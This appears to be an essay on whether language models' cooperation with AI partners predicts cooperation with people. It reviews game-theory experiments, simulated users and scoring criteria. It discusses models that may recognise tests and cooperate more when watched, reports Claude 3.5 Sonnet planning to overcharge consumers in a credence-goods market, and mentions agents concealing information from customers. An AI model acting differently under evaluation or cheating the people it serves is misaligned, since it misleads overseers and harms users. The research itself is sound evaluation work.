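The overall mean is 50. A and B each have a model effect of +10 and C has −20, while the partner effects are +20, 0 and −20. For A with partner 1, these add up to 50 + 10 + 20 = 80. A actually cooperated 90 percent of the time, so the pairing effect is the remaining +10. The other pairing effects are calculated the same way.

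| Model | Partner 1 | Partner 2 | Partner 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | 0 | −10 |
| B | −10 | 0 | +10 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B have the same average but opposite pairing effects, so which of them cooperates more with people depends on how people play. If everyone plays like partner 1, A cooperates 90 percent of the time and B 70 percent, but these rates fall to 30 and 50 percent if everyone plays like partner 3. If a share *p* of people play like partner 1 and the rest like partner 3, A cooperates 30 + 60*p* percent of the time and B 50 + 20*p* percent, so A cooperates more only when *p* is above one half. C cooperates least in every case.

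The ranking of real models can also reverse when their partner changes. In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025), five models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against one another and against simple programs. GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a program that always cooperated, but in only one round with a program that defected in the first round and then always cooperated. The older text-davinci-003 cooperated in one round with the first program and nine with the second. These are single games with old models, but the cooperation rates differ by 90 and 80 percentage points.

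Affonso's data suggest that newer models could also switch ranks, because GPT-4.1 Mini reciprocates more strongly than Ministral 14B. If people cooperated with these models as often as they did with GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1 Mini would cooperate about 34 percent of the time without chat and 54 percent with it, while Ministral would cooperate about 36 percent of the time without chat and 44 percent with it. Adding chat could therefore reverse their ranking even if both models responded to their partner's moves exactly as before.

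To estimate these effects, researchers need several models to meet the same partners, and each pair to meet more than once. With only one meeting per pair, they can't tell a pairing effect from chance. If the partners include both AI systems and people, researchers can check whether a model's pairing effects are mostly positive with one kind and mostly negative with the other. That would mean the model treats the two kinds of partner differently, beyond any difference in how much models in general cooperate with each kind.

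### Experiments with real people

Of the five models in the study by Akata and colleagues, only GPT-4 also played people. Each of the 195 participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of a coordination game called the battle of the sexes. In the coordination game, players earn points only if they choose the same option. One player earns 10 points from the first option and 7 from the second, and the other earns the reverse. The researchers told participants that they might face a person or an artificial agent, but everyone played GPT-4. One group played the ordinary version, and the other played a version that had to predict its partner's next move before choosing its own.

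The researchers had already tested both versions with a program that alternated between the options, as people often do. Ordinary GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite and matched the program in 50 percent of rounds, while the predicting version matched it in 80 percent. The predicting version also coordinated better with people, who scored 0.74 points more on average (95 percent interval 0.32 to 1.15). It is encouraging that the same version did better with both kinds of partner, but with only two versions to rank, a random guess would have been right half the time.

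Anwar and Georgalos paired people with GPT-5.2 and varied whether they could chat with it. The model opened with cooperation in at least 89 percent of matches in every condition. People opened with cooperation in 50 to 65 percent of matches without chat and in 85 to 93 percent when they could chat before every round. When cooperation broke down in matches without chat, the person defected first 99.6 percent of the time.

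The model's strategy nevertheless appeared to change. Tit-for-tat best described 90 percent of its play without chat, but only 47 percent when people could chat once before a match. Another 43 percent then fit a harsher strategy that never forgives a defection. Anwar and Georgalos attribute the apparent change to people's behaviour, since the model's opening moves hardly varied.

A cooperation score can mislead in the same way. Chat nearly doubled the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated, even with the same model. That share also varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 36 points across 54 participants without chat, compared with about 20 points across the average cooperation rates of Affonso's 25 models. The two measures differ, since the first counts only mutual cooperation, but cooperation may depend more on the person a model faces than on which model it is.

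This problem affects the model's first move less because that move comes before the person has done anything. In the Osaka bargaining experiment, for example, GPT-5.4's opening offers to people hardly varied. But a selfish player can also have good reasons to open generously, so a steady first move doesn't by itself show a cooperative disposition.

A model can also do worse with people because the two sides misunderstand each other. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested this with GPT-5 and abstract figures made of geometric shapes. One partner described a figure and the other tried to pick it out. They swapped roles after each turn, for 50 turns in five blocks of ten. Both partners wanted the same result, so selfishness could not explain a failure. The first experiment kept data from 109 people, who were not told whether their partner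 was human.

| Pair | Correct in first block | Correct in last block |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | about 99% |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% |

If people and models each contributed a fixed amount to a pair's success, mixed pairs would score halfway between all-human and all-model pairs, at about 68 percent in the first block and 96 percent in the last. They scored about 14 points lower than that in the first block and 26 points lower in the last, so the pairing effect grew as the partners gained experience.

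Pairs of people used analogies such as "the ice skater" and cut their descriptions from 20 words to 6, while pairs of models described the shapes in detail and still used 56 words at the end. In a second experiment, the researchers told GPT-5 to write short analogies. Two copies of GPT-5 with these instructions did very well. GPT-5's messages to people also became as short as those between people, but these mixed pairs still made more mistakes than pairs of people.

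Jones and colleagues conclude that forming conventions is "a property of a dyad", not of an individual. They also note that even pairs of AI systems failed in an earlier study where partners never swapped roles, so success between models may depend on the set-up. The experiment measures an ability, not a willingness to make sacrifices. Still, a near-perfect score between two copies of the model would have been a very poor guide to how well it works with people.

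Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, studied a market in which a model can cheat people. In markets for credence goods, such as car repairs or medical treatment, the seller, or expert, knows what the customer needs and the customer doesn't. Each consumer in the experiment was equally likely to have a big or a small problem, and solving it was worth 10 points. A treatment that cost the expert 6 points solved either problem, and one that cost 2 solved only the small one. Consumers saw the experts' prices and could pick an expert or stay out of the market and keep 1.6 points.

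Claude 3.5 Sonnet played the experts, first with AI consumers and then with human ones. When experts had no duty to solve the problem, none of the AI consumers went to an expert, while 44 to 50 percent of the human consumers did. With human consumers, the model had instructions to maximise its earnings, and it always planned to provide the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one, as it had with AI consumers under the same instructions.

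In the basic version with human consumers, the model charged 5 points. A consumer who went to it could expect 0.5 × 10 − 5 = 0 points, compared with 1.6 for staying away. The AI consumers lost nothing because none of them bought anything. A test that counted only cheated customers would have found none among them, although the expert's plans were just as dishonest as they were with people. The expert's conduct with AI consumers predicted its conduct with people, but the AI consumers' outcomes did not. The model was also instructed to maximise earnings, so any disposition of its own could have had little effect on its choices.

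In a very small study by Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, ten people played against the best-performing model from a prisoner's dilemma tournament. The study reports how often the people cooperated with the model, but not how often the model cooperated with them.

| Study | Model that met people | Did the same model also meet AI partners? | People in the study |
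|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | GPT-4, two versions | Yes | 195 |
| Anwar and Georgalos | GPT-5.2 | No | 234, of whom 180 met the model |
| Jones and colleagues | GPT-5, two prompts | Yes | 109 and 142 |
| Erlei | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | About 600 consumers who met the model |
| Singh and colleagues | The best performer | Yes, and simple programs | 10 |

None of these studies can show whether the models that cooperate most with AI partners also cooperate most with people, because each had only one model play with people.

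Participant payments are not the main obstacle to a study with many models, because 20 people per model could be enough to give reliable scores. Suppose models' true cooperation rates have a variance of 400 (a standard deviation of 20 points), partner effects have a variance of 900, and pairing effects and chance together add another 900 per match. If each model meets a different set of 20 people, its average has an error variance of (900 + 900)/20 = 90 and a reliability of 400/490 = 0.82. If every model meets the same 20 people, partner effects cancel out when the models are compared, so the error variance falls to 900/20 = 45 and the reliability rises to 0.90.

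With 25 models, either design takes 500 matches. Participants in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment each played seven matches and earned £14.89 on average. At that rate, 72 participants could play 504 matches for about £1,070. Each would meet only seven models, which would lower the reliability slightly. The experiment would be a good start, though it would cover one game instead of Affonso's 38, and the estimate leaves out laboratory time and model fees. Adding more participants would not solve the shortage of unrelated models.

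### Simulated users

To avoid recruiting people, many researchers have one language model play the user while they test another. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that evaluations should measure how well AI systems work with people. They propose testing a system alone first, then with simulated people while its design is still changing, and finally with real participants before deployment. They think simulated people probably show too little bias, fatigue, emotion and diversity to replace real ones.

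Cohen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared simulated users with real people in *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions*. GPT-4o played an AI agent whose goals partly conflicted with the user's. In two scenarios it was a hiring manager negotiating over salary and starting date, and in the other three it had a reason to conceal something, such as the fact that a product didn't suit the customer. The researchers ran 2,000 conversations in which GPT-4o also played the user, then repeated the scenarios with 290 real people. They varied features of the agent, including its warmth and whether the user could sometimes see its reasoning.

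In the simulated hiring negotiations, the user's personality had the strongest effects. With real people, the agent's features mattered more, especially whether its reasoning was visible. In the sales scenario, visible reasoning lowered an AI judge's ratings of truthfulness when the customers were simulated but raised them when the customers were real, so a developer relying on the simulations would have drawn the wrong conclusion about this feature.

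The contrast over personality is less convincing. The researchers gave half of the simulated users low agreeableness, but only 25 of the 290 real participants scored low on it, so the human study had little chance of detecting any effect of low agreeableness. The analysis also doesn't test whether individual effects are larger than chance would produce. And because the study used only one model, it can't show whether simulated users would rank several models correctly.

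Simulated people may also react more strongly than real people do. In Erlei's market, making experts legally responsible for solving the problem raised participation from 0 to 100 percent among AI consumers, and from 44 to 78 percent among human consumers who faced the basic version of the model. The increase was about three times as large among AI consumers, although prices differed somewhat between the two markets. Cohen and colleagues cite a similar result from a replication of 156 psychology experiments, in which language models reproduced 73 to 81 percent of the main effects, but at two to three times their size in people.

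Exaggeration matters for cooperation because a model that reciprocates will behave more extremely with an extreme partner. In the invented example, model A would score higher than model B with simulated users who nearly all cooperated, even if most real customers behaved more like partner 3. A simulated user is also a language model, so agreement between scores with AI partners and scores with simulated users may show only that the two kinds of partner are similar.

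Simulated users can be useful without being perfect. If they get the direction of an effect right, they can help developers discard bad designs early, and training them on real conversations could make them more realistic. They seem useful for finding problems, since a model that cheats simulated customers gives developers a reason to investigate before any person uses it. Good results are less informative, because simulated customers may be too cautious, as Erlei's AI consumers were, to fall for something that would fool a person.

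Researchers can test a simulation by running a few models with both real people and simulated users. If the simulated users reproduce the models' cooperation ranking and the size of the gaps between them, there is some reason to trust simulated results for other models on the same task. Reproducing only the average cooperation rate does not help in choosing a model.

### Models that recognise a test

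A model might also cooperate because it detects that it is being tested. Suppose two models each cooperate in 80 percent of test games. The first would cooperate at that rate anywhere. The second detects 90 percent of tests, and cooperates in 85 percent of those and 35 percent of the rest, which averages to 80 percent (0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 35). If the second model never mistakes ordinary use for a test, it would cooperate there only 35 percent of the time, 45 points less than the first.

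Using real people as partners doesn't remove this problem. Customers rarely give a chatbot a table of payoffs and ask it to choose between J and F, so a laboratory game looks like a test whether the partner is a person or an AI. If some models respond more than others to the signs of a test, those signs can make scores with AI and human partners correlate, just as a shared format can.

There is good evidence that models notice such signs. Most models recognised the game that Barrie and Törnberg showed them, and Claude Sonnet 4 took repeated rules as a hint from the experimenter. It is less clear how much this changes their cooperation. The reasoning models tested by Jung and colleagues cooperated more when future opponents could see their choices, but those opponents, unlike a researcher who only records the results, might reward a good reputation.

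Erlei's experiment offers some evidence against a large effect. When the consumers were AIs, the prompt told Claude to "pretend" to be a participant. When they were human, it told Claude that it was a real participant and that its choices would affect real people's payments. Claude still chose the cheap treatment whenever the rules allowed it and charged the higher price whenever it could.

This is only partly reassuring. Both prompts also told the model not to break character, which may have suggested role-play even when the money was real. The model also had instructions to maximise its earnings, so it may have cheated whether or not it believed people would lose money. The experiment would have been more informative if the model had been free to choose between its own earnings and the consumer's.

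A better check would give several models the same decision in three forms: described as a test, described as real, and embedded in an ordinary request with no description. For example, a model acting as a booking agent could choose to give up part of its commission to get a customer a better deal. If a model cooperates equally in all three forms, test recognition is an unlikely explanation for its score. If all the models cooperate 10 points less in the ordinary request, their scores are too high but their ranking is still correct. If only some do, the ranking is unreliable too.

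### What the score should predict

Researchers have to choose a measure of behaviour toward people before they can test whether a score predicts it. They could use the model's choices, the outcome for the person, or how cooperative the person found the model. Psychologists call this measure the criterion, and changing it can reverse a ranking of models.

In Erlei's markets between AI systems, four experts and four consumers earned a total of 24 points when the experts were liable, whatever instructions the experts had. The instructions did affect who got the points.

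| Instruction to the AI expert | Consumers' earnings | Experts' earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise your own payoff | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| Care only about fairness | 15.7 | 8.3 |
| Maximise the total payoff | 8.6 | 15.4 |

All three experts are equally cooperative if the criterion is total earnings, but not if it is what the consumers receive. By that second measure, the fair expert ranks first, the openly selfish one second, and the one instructed to maximise the total last. Overcharging doesn't change the total, so an instruction to maximise only the total gives an expert no reason to avoid it.

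The model's own choices are the closest measure of a disposition, because they show what it gives up and researchers can account for the person's previous moves. But better choices don't always leave people better off. In the prisoner's dilemmas run by Akata and colleagues, mutual cooperation was slightly more common with the version of GPT-4 that predicted the other player's moves, but people's scores rose by only 0.10 points, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.51.

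Outcomes are closer to what a customer or regulator cares about, but they need a comparison, such as what people would have had without the model. When experts had no duty to solve the problem, four human consumers who faced the basic version of Erlei's AI expert earned a total of 3.6 points. They would have earned 6.4 by staying away, and groups with human experts earned 7.4. Outcomes also depend on the model's skill and on what the person does. For example, GPT-5 often failed to help people find the right figure, with no sign that it was being selfish.

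*Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, which measures how people experience a partner. People rate 14 statements from 1 to 6, including one about whether they felt the agent made its goals clear. The researchers tested the scale in three studies with 409 people. Its reliability, measured by how well the statements agree with one another, was at least 0.90 in nearly every comparison and 0.93 on average.

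In one of the studies, 94 students played Hanabi, a card game in which players win or lose together and can see every hand but their own. Each student played with another person and with two programs, neither of them a language model, and then rated how cooperative each partner was. They rated people 4.1 on average, a program based on human strategies 3.7, and a program trained by playing with that one 2.4. Agents that learn with a single partner typically play well with that partner and badly with others, so an agent could play extremely well with its AI training partner and still be the one people find least cooperative. Before giving their ratings, the students learned what kind of partner they had played with, which may explain part of the small gap between people and the program based on human strategies.

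The scale seems to measure competence more than willingness to make sacrifices. When the partner was human, scores correlated at 0.84 with competence ratings and at 0.55 with warmth ratings. If the competence ratings have a reliability of 0.90, correcting for random error raises the first correlation to about 0.91, so other traits would explain little of the remaining variation in scores. The scale was also highly reliable when 133 electric car drivers used it to rate a route planner, whose help involves no sacrifice.

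The same team's Teaming Perception Scale comes closer to measuring cooperation, meaning accepting a loss to benefit others. It covers the partner's and the person's own contributions and support, and the feeling of being a team. But its three statements about the person's own contribution had a reliability of only 0.37 to 0.78.

People can also rate a partner highly for bad reasons. In Cohen and colleagues' hiring negotiations, people rated the agent as less truthful when they could see its reasoning. They may have been right to trust it less once they saw its goals conflicted with theirs. But a developer who wanted high ratings would have an incentive to hide the reasoning, which would make the agent seem more cooperative without improving how it treats anyone.

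The outcome for the person seems the best main criterion for deployment decisions, with ratings as a supplement. What a model gives up for a person, given how that person has behaved, is the better criterion for judging whether models have a general disposition. Researchers should choose a criterion before they collect the data, because testing three unrelated criteria at the usual 5 percent level gives a 14 percent chance (1 − 0.95³) that at least one correlation looks significant by luck.
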